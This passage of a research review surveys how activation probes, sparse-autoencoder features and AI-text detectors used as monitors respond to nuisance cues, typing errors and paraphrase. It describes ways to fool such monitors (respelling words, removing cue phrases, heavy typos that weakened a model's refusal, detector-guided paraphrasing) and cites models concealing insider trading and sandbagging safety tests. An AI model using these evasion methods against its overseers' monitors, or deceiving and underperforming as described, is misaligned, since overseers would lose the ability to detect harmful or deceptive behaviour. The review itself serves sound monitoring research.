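Wang and colleagues could not vary how closely format followed harmfulness, because the datasets fixed that. Klein, working on other subjects, varied how closely a nuisance feature, which a probe should ignore, followed the target it should detect. For each of four tasks, Klein trained 70 probes on two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters, using different layers and methods. The nuisance matched the target in 50%, 70% or 90% of the training texts. Human writers or a language model then edited the test texts so that only the nuisance changed. A nuisance sensitivity of 0 means that these edits leave the probe's score unchanged on average, and 1 means that they move it as far as a change in the target would.

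These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B when the nuisance matched the target in 90% of the training texts. "Equally accurate" probes are those whose AUROC was statistically within 0.01 of the best. The last three columns give the sensitivity of the probe a developer would get using each of three selection methods.

| Target and nuisance | Range among equally accurate probes | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen on conflicting cases | The same, with erasure available |
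|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service; of its food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Surgeon or nurse; gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Negative product review; first-person words | 0.11–0.22 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Negative product review; negation words | 0.03–0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

On the biographies of surgeons and nurses, 65 probes were as accurate as the best one, which had an AUROC of 0.998. Changing only the pronouns, first name and other gendered words moved the score of one of these probes by 9% of the distance between the two occupations, and the score of another by 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer the less sensitive probe. Slightly more accurate probes were not consistently less sensitive either, since the correlation between accuracy and sensitivity was positive in some tasks and negative in others.

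The product reviews help separate the effect of training data from the effect of ordinary language. Negation words such as "not" and "never" appear in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person words appear in about two thirds of both. When Klein selected training texts so that each nuisance matched the target 90% of the time, the probes became at least as sensitive to first-person words as to negation. So a probe can learn a cue that is unrelated to its subject outside the training set. For a harm probe, such a cue might be prompt length or the style of whichever model generated the prompts.

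When the nuisance matched the target only half the time, most of this systematic effect disappeared. The net shift stayed within 0.08 in either direction for the biographies and both kinds of product review, but restaurant reviews still showed sensitivities of up to 0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Edits to the food sentence still moved individual scores substantially, some up and some down. Klein attributes part of this to the model, which represents good opinions of food and of service along similar directions. Balanced training data can't fully correct for that.

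Developers often can't balance their data perfectly, so Klein also tested ways to choose among finished probes. One is to compare them only on conflicting cases, such as reviews that praise the food and complain about the service. This lowered sensitivity wherever the default choice was sensitive, and reduced AUROC by at most 0.012 on average. Another is to add candidates made by erasing the direction that best separates the nuisance before training the probe. With these included, sensitivity fell in every task, though not always to zero.

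Both remedies require the developer to name the nuisance and label some examples for it, which is feasible for gender or negation. But a person trying to evade a harm probe will keep whatever change works, and that change may involve a cue the developer never thought of.

Klein's appendix includes a case closer to content moderation, in which the target was toxicity in online comments and the nuisance was any mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people. After training on data where the two mostly coincided, the most accurate probes tended to score harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither. Moderating with these probes would repeat the mistaken removals that drove some TikTok creators to algospeak, and would also give other toxic comments lower scores.

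The measurements are limited because language models checked the edits, and only the restaurant reviews had human labels for comparison. The probes were also all linear, and none of the four main tasks involved harmful requests.

### Where probes do better than word counts

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports one case in which probes succeed where word counts fail, which they could not do if they only counted words indirectly. The researchers trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which a model's output could lead to significant harm, such as medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote the roughly 8,000 training messages. Its first attempts relied too much on particular words, so the researchers had it write closely matched pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes messages. They also removed messages that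 a word-count classifier could label from a few words, such as "minor" or "trivial".

McKenzie and colleagues' main probe had an average AUROC of 0.916 on six outside datasets, including medical dialogues and conversations with a chatbot. A word-count classifier trained on the same messages did far worse. This was partly inevitable, because the filtering had removed the examples from which a word counter learns best. But the probe was trained without those examples too, and it still learned something that carried over to real conversations. In Klein's terms, the filtering had moved ρ towards 0.5 before training.

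The probe still reacted to individual words. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but passed the same question without "emergency". Polite vocabulary had the opposite effect, and a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering" could get through. The researchers wrote these examples by hand to find weaknesses, so we can't use them to estimate how often such errors occur. Overall, the probe seems useful but limited. It caught 43% of high-stakes messages at a false positive rate of 1%, while the best language model that the researchers prompted for the task caught 55%.

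Another way to compare probes with word counts is to write test questions whose wording suggests the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this for three properties of a request to an AI assistant: whether answering it needs outside information, whether it needs any calculation or comparison, and whether it asks the assistant to change something, such as by making a booking. In one misleading query, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and the user asks how many it lists. The title suggests that the assistant needs to check a live inventory, but the query already contains the answer.

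The researchers trained probes and text classifiers on the same 1,600 queries. An answer counted as correct only if all three properties were right. For Llama 3.1 8B the results were:

| Method | 920 ordinary queries | 220 misleading queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on activations | 94.02% | 60.45% |
| Word counts | 83.26% | 38.64% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.13% | 37.27% |

The probes beat word counts by 11 percentage points on ordinary queries and by 22 on misleading ones, so they must use information that word counts lack. But the misleading words did affect the probes, whose own scores fell by 34 points on those queries. Choo and colleagues found similar results in the other three models they tested.

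The drop in accuracy varied by property. On queries designed to mislead about calculation, the probe was right 67% of the time and the word counter 44%, which is worse than chance. On queries designed to mislead about whether the user wanted something changed, the probe was right 97% of the time and the word counter 79%. The study's labelling rule for this second property depends on the verbs of the request. "Find a hotel" asks for no change, while "book" does. Words and meaning are therefore hard to separate completely. Even where a verb determines the label, a detector has to work out which verb expresses the request, and the probe did this better than the word counter.

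Choo and colleagues found that probing a model worked better than asking it, the reverse of Wang's result. When they gave Llama 3.1 8B four worked examples and asked it to classify the ordinary queries, it got all three properties right only 68% of the time, far less often than the probe did. Neither method is better in general, because a probe can do well on a property that the model struggles to put into words or fail on one that the model names easily, depending on the examples used to train the probe.

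Researchers can also remove the obvious words. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) describes short stories that evoke an emotion without naming it. In one rage story, a father discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. The matched neutral story has the same people and objects, but the fund has grown. In an earlier test with 96 such stories and their neutral versions, Keeman's probes separated emotional from neutral stories with an AUROC of 1.000 on six models. They were only 1% to 7% worse at identifying the emotion in these stories than in texts full of emotion words.

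These probes can't have depended on words like "furious", but they may have depended on other words, since a story of betrayal contains more withdrawals and violations than a story of routine banking. A simple tool that adds up the positive and negative associations of words also scored the newer, larger set of emotional stories differently from their neutral versions, though the difference was much weaker.

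### Deception, which no word marks

Few words mark a statement as deceptive, since a lie and an honest mistake can consist of the same words. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed a method for training a deception probe that later researchers adopted. They present the same factual statement as the model's own response twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to distinguish the two cases from the activations on the statement. They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe is trained on the activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the "largest" or "smallest" that follows.

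No word in the statement reveals the label, but the instructions differ, and attention can carry traces of "honest" or "deceptive" forward to the statement's tokens. The probe therefore needs to be tested in situations without such an instruction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on datasets that include a model concealing insider trading and a model deliberately underperforming on a safety test, a result a word-list detector could hardly match. Later work found that such probes also flag harmless fiction and role play, so they may respond to any departure from plain factual statement.

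Natarajan and colleagues then tested the method on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B, and the average AUROC was only 0.689. The probe did best where the test most resembled its training instruction, reaching 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie. On a dataset where the model has an incentive to misstate facts it knows, the AUROC was 0.374, meaning that the probe tended to score honest answers higher than dishonest ones.

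The researchers trained 2,000 probes to see which training choices affected performance. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the topic and structure of the factual statements accounted for only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of the statements. The figures also fit another explanation, that the probes respond partly to traces of the particular instruction. The two explanations are hard to tell apart as long as training uses an instruction to create the intention.

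More specific instructions improved the probes. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. When they picked the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results, the average AUROC rose to 0.797. A developer can't see the results before choosing a pair, so this is an upper limit for these probes. The best single probe, which they selected on separate examples, averaged 0.721.

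Probes trained on part of a test dataset did much better, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. This result calls for the same caution as the 98% accuracy of Wang's probes on familiar data, because the activations may contain a clear sign of deception in each dataset, or each dataset may have its own giveaway. In either case, a deception probe's weak point is a kind of deception that the training instructions did not resemble, rather than a word that someone could avoid.

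### Toxic comments and film reviews

How much meaning a probe needs also depends on the property it detects. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.976 for a toxicity probe and 0.975 for a sentiment probe, both using Qwen2.5-7B, so the two tasks look alike by this measure.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied what produces such scores in a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B. They replaced part of each layer's computation with a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and approximates that computation with a few active features. They then traced which features contributed to a probe's score on a given text.

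For toxicity, two features in the first layer carried most of the signal. One is active on insults about a person's intelligence or sanity, and the other on strong swear words and slurs. Such a probe is close to a keyword filter with a well-chosen list. The researchers also switched off the features that contributed to the toxicity score but not to the model's prediction of the next token. The score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the predicted token never changed. The probe therefore relied mostly on features the model didn't need to predict the next token, although a single token is a narrow test of behaviour.

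Sentiment had no comparable shortcut. The most informative feature was about equally active on positive and negative film reviews, so it seems to indicate that a text is a review, not that it is favourable. Another feature was active on superlatives, even when they were part of a proper name. Palit and colleagues suggest that a list of separate features only partly captures the opinion in a review, because that opinion depends on how the whole sentence fits together, including its negations and metaphors.

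This difference affects whether respelling words can fool a probe. A first-layer feature is computed before the model has done much to piece a broken-up word back together, so respelling a slur might lower a toxicity score much as it defeats a keyword filter. But someone who wanted to hide a bad review from a sentiment probe would have no short list of words to respell.

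## Whether sparse autoencoder features read words or meaning

Badly chosen harmful examples can train a probe to detect a word instead of the intended property. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this problem in training because it learns without labels. But a developer who wants to detect deception still needs labelled text to find out which SAE features respond to it, and can mistake a feature that responds to a word for one that responds to deception.

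### Picking features by contrast

Developers usually choose features by contrastive selection. They run texts with and without a given property through the model, record how active each feature is on each text, and keep the features whose activity differs most between the two sets. They name these features after the difference, so features selected by comparing deceptive texts with honest ones become "deception features".

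Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined what this method finds when the property is reasoning. Their reasoning texts were worked solutions to hard maths problems and step-by-step answers to general questions, and their comparison set was ordinary web text. They took 1,000 texts from each collection, 64 tokens long, and noted each feature's highest activation anywhere in a text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d:

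d = (average on reasoning texts − average on ordinary texts) / s

Here s is the standard deviation within the sets, which measures how much the activations vary from text to text. By convention, a d of 0.8 is large. The top 100 features had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the model, the layer and the reasoning dataset.

Even so, a single feature of this kind is a weak detector. When Ma and colleagues ranked one model's features by AUROC instead, the top 100 averaged only 0.67. The selected features also depended heavily on the dataset. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 features selected with the maths solutions were also selected with the general answers. If the method found features for reasoning itself, the two lists should overlap much more.

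### Why a sparse code keeps the cue

An SAE has to reproduce each activation while using few features. Ma and colleagues argue that this requirement favours recurring words over reasoning, and they illustrate the argument with a simplified activation:

h = a·v₁ + b·g

The direction v₁ stands for a cue that recurs in many reasoning texts, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g stands for everything else that makes a text count as reasoning, which varies from text to text because people can phrase the same argument and divide it into steps in many ways. The vector g is spread at random over k − 1 other directions, and b sets its overall strength.

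Suppose the SAE has exactly one feature for each of these k directions, all perpendicular and of length one. Without any pressure to use few features, it could reproduce h perfectly. With that pressure, it chooses the feature values z that minimise

‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The columns of W are the k directions. The first term is the squared error, and the second is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z.

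Because the directions are perpendicular, we can solve for each value separately. If x is the component of h along one direction, the best z for that direction minimises (x − z)² + λ|z|. For positive z, the slope of this expression is 2(z − x) + λ, which is zero at z = x − λ/2. If x is smaller than λ/2, that point is negative, so the best choice is z = 0. The argument for negative x is the same with the signs reversed. The penalty therefore moves each value towards zero by λ/2 and sets any value smaller than λ/2 in magnitude to zero.

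The cue is a single large value, so it shrinks from a to a − λ/2 and survives. The rest consists of many values with a typical size of b/√(k − 1), which gets smaller as k grows. Ma and colleagues prove that the squared strength the code keeps from the rest is, on average, at most

b² × 2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

Here u is the cut-off λ/2 divided by the typical size of a value, and φ(u) is the height of the standard bell curve at u.

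For example, let a = b = 1, so that the cue and the rest start out equally strong, and let λ = 0.4. Every value then moves 0.2 towards zero. The cue falls from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared strength, however large k is. The rest does much worse:

| Directions that share the rest | Typical size in each | u | Share of the rest kept, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 1 | 48% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 2 | 5.4% |
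| 400 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.007% |

With 100 directions, the code represents a reasoning text almost entirely by the word "wait". Contrastive selection then finds the "wait" feature because it is the main difference left between the two sets. Ma and colleagues prove a similar bound for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest values instead of using a penalty.

The argument doesn't require v₁ to be a word, because the penalty favours anything stable and concentrated in one direction. If a model represented "this request is harmful" along a single direction, that direction would serve as v₁ and the code would keep it. The argument therefore applies to a property only if the model spreads it across many directions, which has to be tested by experiment. The example also fixes the directions in advance, whereas a real SAE learns them and could learn one for a pattern that recurs within g. Ma and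 colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs learn.

### Adding the words without the reasoning

If a feature responds to reasoning, a few stray words should not activate it. To test this, Ma and colleagues listed the tokens on which each of the top 100 features was most active. They inserted some of these tokens, usually three, into ordinary web texts of 64 tokens. They tried eight insertion methods, such as putting the tokens at the front, scattering them or inserting common two-word sequences. For each feature, they compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones and recorded the largest effect.

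The researchers ran the test in 22 configurations, which differed in the model, the layer, the reasoning dataset or the ranking method. In the 14 main configurations, the added tokens significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features. In the other eight, the range was 43% to 96%.

These percentages include effects as small as d = 0.2. Large effects (d of at least 0.8) occurred in 23% to 66% of features in the main configurations, but in only 1% to 8% in two older Gemma 2 models, so dependence on single tokens varies a lot between models.

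For one layer of Gemma 3 12B, Ma and colleagues also compared the altered texts with real reasoning texts. The added tokens raised the average activation from 416.5 to 549.8, close to the 558.3 on reasoning texts. The median rose from 26.2 to 68.5, only about a third of the way to the 144.2 on reasoning texts. The test shows that words alone can activate many of these features, but it doesn't rule out that the features also respond to something in the reasoning.

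Another measurement shows the resemblance to a keyword filter more directly. For each feature, Ma and colleagues calculated the share of its total activation that came from its 30 strongest tokens. In the main configurations, this share exceeded half for 30% to 78% of the features.

### Keeping the reasoning without the words

Someone who wants to evade a monitor has the opposite aim, to keep the content but remove the words that reveal it. Ma and colleagues tested this on features that had not responded to inserted tokens, taking up to 20 from each configuration, for a total of 248 in the main configurations.

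For each feature, Google's Gemini 3 Pro received the tokens and passages that activated the feature most, and guessed what pattern the feature detected. Gemini then wrote ordinary texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning. It also paraphrased the reasoning passages, with instructions to preserve their content but change their vocabulary and sentence structure. An ordinary text counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original passages. A paraphrase counted against the feature if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once three of each kind had counted against the feature.

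None of the 248 features passed, nor did any of the 126 the researchers tested in the other configurations. One feature in Gemma 3 4B was active on passages in which the model planned an explanation. Gemini found that the feature responded to a stated goal followed by words such as "first", "then", "need" and "must". It was also active on advice to hikers crossing a mountain pass and on instructions for enforcing a privacy policy. When Gemini rewrote the planning passages without these constructions, the feature was no longer active.

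Of the 153 features for which Ma and colleagues report the number of search rounds, three quarters needed at most two. In those cases, at least three paraphrases out of ten or fewer silenced the feature. But Gemini had seen which tokens activated the feature most, which an ordinary user would not know.

It is less clear that these features respond only to words. The advice to hikers and the planning passages both state a goal and the steps it requires, so they share more than vocabulary. The feature may therefore represent a simple meaning that was wrongly labelled "reasoning". Some paraphrases may also have lost part of the reasoning. One that failed to activate its feature was a general remark that powers of ten make large multiplications simpler, while the feature's most active passages included a step-by-step multiplication of 63 by 400. Gemini wrote the paraphrases and made the final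 judgement on each feature.

Ma and colleagues also set a strict standard. To count as genuine, a feature had to respond reliably to reasoning, not respond to phrases that merely accompany it, and stay stable when the wording changed. A few counterexamples were enough to fail it. McKenzie and colleagues' probe for high-stakes conversations would probably fail such a test too, although it was still useful. A monitor's usefulness depends on how often rewording evades it at a realistic threshold, which Ma and colleagues did not measure.

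Features for narrower properties may be more stable. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", where the correct answer is "Anna". Munigety found features that respond to particular names and still responded after the sentence was reworded. However, the reworded sentence still contained the name, so a feature that reads only the word would pass this test. Switching off 15 of these features together left the model correct on 98% of the prompts. A monitor that reads such a feature can therefore fail to fire while the model still completes the task by other means.

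### Meaning spread over features and tokens

Ma and colleagues report results for individual features, and they say that information about reasoning may be spread over many features. In Munigety's experiment, the 15 name features accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, compared with 99.7% for the whole SAE, so most of the information lay outside the features a researcher would have picked out.

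Work on ordinary probes provides some evidence that a small group of directions can carry a general signal. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-play scenarios and tested it on other kinds of deception. They used principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, rather than SAE features. A probe on the full activations had an AUROC of 0.706 on reports that conceal insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Restricting the probe to about 15 well-chosen components raised these figures to 0.929 and 0.832.

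Yoo and Skapars chose these components using labelled examples of the new kinds of deception, so a developer without such examples may not match these figures. They also tried a method that doesn't need them. For each component, a language model read high-scoring and low-scoring passages from the role-play data, described the difference and rated how well it would carry over to other situations. A probe on the 19 highest-rated components reached 0.881 on the insider trading reports but only 0.662 on underperformance. The components that the original probe relied on most seemed to reflect peculiarities of the role-play data. A developer could try the same approach with SAE features, choosing a group that seems likely to generalise instead of the single features that differ most.

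Groups of SAE features are not always stable, however. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested whether the features active on a noun stay active when adjectives come before it. Some of the noun's features switched off, although one would expect "yellow" to add features without removing those for "shovel", since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The change in the active set also did not match people's sense of how much the concept had changed. The sets did capture some meaning, since passages with similar sets often shared a topic, such as political conferences, but they matched human categories no better than the raw activations did.

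The SAE can also introduce instability that the model doesn't have. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that replacing one carefully chosen token could change which SAE features were active while barely changing the model's activations.

A standard SAE learns to reproduce the activation of one token at a time, which may be part of the problem. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) argues that this objective rewards the SAE for representing surface details as well as meaning, because both help it reproduce a token's activation. If so, the sparsity penalty is only one of two reasons why features respond to particular words.

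Several researchers have changed how SAEs are trained to address this. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), one group of features is trained to activate similarly on neighbouring tokens, and the remaining features capture what changes from token to token. The first group came to follow the meaning and context of a passage, and the rest followed its grammar. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) points out that features for concepts often activate on scattered tokens rather than neighbouring ones, so its SAE learns from the average activation over a whole passage. Such a feature should depend less on any single word, but it could still respond to a style or a set of phrases that runs through the passage. Ma and colleagues' paraphrase test would be a good way to check whether it does.

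### Features shared across languages

Translation changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning, so a feature that responds to both a text and its translation probably doesn't depend on particular words. Anthropic asked its Claude models for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Each time, the same core features for smallness and opposites became active and triggered a concept of largeness, which the model expressed in the language of the question. The larger model shared more of its features between languages than the smaller one.

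Researchers also intervened on these features, which came from a transcoder rather than an SAE. They suppressed the "opposite" features and switched on "synonym" features taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in the language of each question, although the synonym features had to be about six times as strong as normal. This is better evidence than shared activity alone because it shows that the model uses the features in the same way in each language.

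The number of features that languages share differs widely between models. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) gave five small models school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, they kept the problems it solved in all six languages and trained SAEs on its activations. They then counted, for each problem and each pair of languages, how many of the 128 active features were the same in both languages.

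| Model | Problems kept | Active features shared between two languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 137 | 87–96% |
| Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | 151 and 202 | 11–15% in the earliest layers studied, 50–62% in the deepest |
| Phi-3 mini | 63 | 1–17% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 | 4–6% |

A feature can be shared without representing a step in the reasoning. Translations of a maths problem contain the same numbers, and a feature that is active on all calculations would also count as shared. To check this, Bogdanov and Huang replaced the values of shared features with values from another language and measured how much the model's next prediction changed. If the features carry information about the problem, values from the same problem should change the prediction less than values from a different one. With ordinary SAEs, this was true in 71% of the comparisons. Many of the shared features therefore seem to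 carry some content, but the percentages in the table overstate how much.

The low figures for Phi and Llama also call for caution, because these models solved the fewest problems in all six languages and their SAEs had the least training data. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) likewise found few shared features in a smaller Llama model (503 out of two million), although that number depends on how strictly one defines sharing. Suppressing the features shared by all 15 languages in that study made the model worse at predicting text in each language by a similar amount.

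At least some models have features that respond to a concept regardless of its wording. The ones found so far are for concepts such as size, opposites and school arithmetic, which are narrower than reasoning or deception. Contrastive selection isn't designed to find these features. If both sets of text are in English, a feature for an English phrase can rank as high as a feature for the idea behind it. A developer could add translations and paraphrases to the set that expresses the concept, and keep only the features that respond to every version.

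### How SAE-based monitors compare with probes

A practical SAE-based monitor usually combines many features. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, built such monitors at OpenAI for a version of GPT-4o, using an SAE with about 512,000 features. For each passage, they recorded the highest activation of every feature. They selected features contrastively, keeping the 1,000 whose averages differed most between positive and negative examples, then trained a linear classifier that could weigh those features against one another.

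With enough labelled examples, these monitors detected harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions better than ordinary probes on the last token. For harassment, ten features did nearly as well as 1,000. Like the toxicity probe result, this suggests that harassment is much more concentrated than reasoning. On film reviews, the SAE-based monitors did worse than ordinary probes when labelled examples were scarce.

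Tillman and Mossing also trained monitors on English passages and tested them on passages in other languages. The monitors lost more accuracy than ordinary probes that had done equally well on English. One would expect this if many of the 1,000 selected features responded to English words rather than to concepts shared across languages, although other explanations are possible. The two methods performed more similarly when they were trained on single messages and tested on longer conversations.

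Earlier comparisons are consistent with this. Tillman and Mossing cite two that found little or no benefit from SAEs across a wide range of datasets, and three in which SAE-based monitors performed worse on unfamiliar data. In their own tests, another method did better on unfamiliar data. They added a question to the end of the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and trained an ordinary probe on the activation just before the model's answer. This method needed fewer labelled examples and matched or beat ordinary probes on unfamiliar data. It requires extra computation because the model has to process the passage again with the question attached.

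## What rewording does to a monitor's score

Typing errors are the mildest form of rewording. They are unintentional, and a language model can usually handle them. When David and colleagues asked Llama 3.1-8B for the capital of "Crance", it replied that they probably meant France and answered Paris. But the activation at the end of the message was rotated 44 degrees from the one for the correctly typed question, which is more than the average of about 35 degrees between two entirely different prompts.

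### Where a typing error does its damage

A typing error changes the direction of an activation vector but barely affects its length. In the three models that David and colleagues studied, hitting a neighbouring key rotated the activation at the mistyped token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, depending on the model and the layer. The effect fell below 15% of its initial size within about ten later tokens.

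If an activation of length R rotates by an angle θ, its tip moves a distance of

2R × sin(θ/2)

Rotating an activation vector of length R by 50 degrees moves its tip by 0.85R. Ten tokens after a typo, David and colleagues measured an average rotation of 4.7 degrees, which moves the tip by 0.08R. A linear probe's score can change by at most this distance times the length of the weight vector w, so the largest possible change is about ten times smaller for the 4.7-degree rotation than for the 50-degree one.

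A probe that reads only the last token of the message is therefore most vulnerable to errors near the end. In the test described in the first section, errors there, such as a typo in the last word and a change to the final punctuation, lowered the true positive rate by 12 percentage points. Most harmful messages kept nearly the same score, but about one in twenty lost 0.49 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

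Probes are less sensitive to some disturbances than to rewording. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) examined the tiny rounding differences that arise when the same prompt runs in a different batch or at a different numerical precision. These differences changed fewer than one probe verdict in a thousand.

Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network on the same activation didn't help, since that probe lost 12.5 percentage points. Using more tokens did. This table gives the loss in true positive rate, in percentage points, at a false positive rate of 1%:

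| Activations the probe uses | A few errors, mostly near the end | Errors in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the message | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Whole message, all tokens weighted equally | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Whole message, with learned weights | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Whole message, highest scores only | 0.5 | 3.9 |

A few tokens with errors hardly change an average over a whole message, but errors in every second word affect most of the values being averaged. Probes that learn which tokens to weight, or that keep only the highest scores, can still use the unaffected tokens.

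A developer can also keep the single-position probe and move it further from the errors. David and colleagues added about 30 neutral tokens after the user's message, trained the probe on the last of these, and discarded the extra tokens before the model replied. The true positive rate was 99.3% without errors and 98.7% with the few errors near the end. This added less than four milliseconds to a single request. Training the original probe on messages with typing errors helped less, raising the rate on mistyped messages from 85.4% to 93.8%.

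Heavy errors can also weaken the model's own refusals. Llama refused to help someone "break in the pentagon", but when half the words contained typos, it went on to describe the building's security measures. Across three models and 294 pairs of replies to harmful prompts, errors shifted 15 replies towards compliance and 12 towards refusal. The shifts towards compliance occurred mostly when every second word contained an error.

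### Why an unfamiliar dataset costs more

These results come from probes trained and tested on the same 29 datasets. David and colleagues also trained probes on 28 of the datasets and tested them on the remaining one. Seven of the held-out datasets contained both harmful and harmless messages. On these, the single-position probe caught an average of only 38.9% of the harmful messages before typing errors were added, at a false positive rate of 1% with the threshold reset for each dataset. The typing errors lowered that average by 3.5 points.

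A typing error changes only a few characters of a message, while a new dataset can change the topic, format, length and style all at once. If the probe has learned to associate a certain style with harmful messages, as in Klein's examples of nuisance features, its score depends on a pattern that the new dataset doesn't share. In one extreme case, the held-out dataset consisted of harmless conversations in which a model uses software tools, and all five kinds of probe flagged more than 97% of them at the standard threshold.

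The 3.5-point drop understates the effect of errors, because when a probe already misses most attacks in a dataset, errors can make it miss only a few more. On held-out datasets where the probe still worked well, errors reduced detection about as much as on familiar data. The extra tokens helped on held-out datasets too, but they raised the average true positive rate on clean messages only to 47.2%. The repair works for typing errors because their effect is local, but a user who rewrites a whole request in a style missing from the training data creates a different problem.

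### Paraphrase against detectors of AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text have the longest record of being tested with deliberate paraphrase, going back to at least 2023. These detectors examine the finished text. Some measure how predictable the words are to a language model, some are classifiers trained on labelled examples, and others look for a watermark, a statistical pattern that the generating model adds by favouring certain words.

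In an early and influential test, *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) trained a paraphrasing model called DIPPER and used it to rewrite text from GPT-2 XL. At a false positive rate of 1%, the share of texts caught by DetectGPT, a detector based on predictability, fell from 70.3% to 4.6%, and the share caught by watermark detection fell from 100% to 57.2%. DIPPER paraphrased each text once, without feedback from the detectors, and an automatic similarity measure rated nearly all the paraphrases as close in meaning to the originals.

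Krishna and colleagues also proposed a defence in which the company that runs a model stores everything the model writes and compares suspicious text with it. With 15 million stored outputs, this caught 97.3% of paraphrased book passages and 80.4% of paraphrased Wikipedia passages, again at a false positive rate of 1%. Searching by shared words worked better than searching by a numerical summary of meaning, so the paraphrases must have kept many distinctive words.

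The defence works only for models whose outputs someone has stored, which excludes models that people run on their own computers. It also raises privacy concerns and needs about 50 tokens of text to work well. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) cites a later finding that five rounds of paraphrasing can reduce the defence's accuracy by 75%. It is unclear whether the search fails on these texts because they no longer have the original meaning.

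Three years later, DIPPER is much less effective. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested it on nine detectors, along with a method that replaces about a fifth of the words with synonyms. These are the shares of AI-written texts that five of the detectors caught at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Detector | Unaltered text | After DIPPER | After synonym replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
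| Binoculars | 74% | 68% | 30% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 69% | 59% | 22% |
| Lastde | 41% | 18% | 9% |
| RADAR | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 23% | 19% | 17% |

The first three detectors measure how predictable a text is, and replacing likely words with less likely synonyms makes it less predictable. RADAR and the RoBERTa classifier are trained on examples, and synonyms affected them much less, although they caught few texts even before the substitution.

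DIPPER raised the AUROC of five of the nine detectors, even though all nine caught fewer texts at the strict threshold. Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935. This can happen because rewriting makes the scores of AI-written texts more alike. Suppose four human texts score 1, 2, 3 and 4, four AI texts score 0, 0, 9 and 9, and the threshold is 5. The detector catches half the AI texts, and its AUROC is 0.5. If rewriting moves all the AI texts to 4.5, the AUROC rises to 1 and the detector catches none of them.

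Shill and Nandi explain that the paraphraser leaves its own traces in the text. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) found the same with a different rewriting model, since one round of light rewriting never lowered a detector's AUROC.

Paraphrasing still works well when the paraphraser takes the detector into account. According to *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025), rewriting guided by a detector can drastically reduce detection, mostly with little or no loss of text quality. Shill and Nandi cite a paraphraser trained to evade detectors, which caught an average of 0.1% of the texts it had rewritten, at a false positive rate of 1%. So the outcome depends more on how strongly a paraphrase is optimized for evasion than on how many words it changes.

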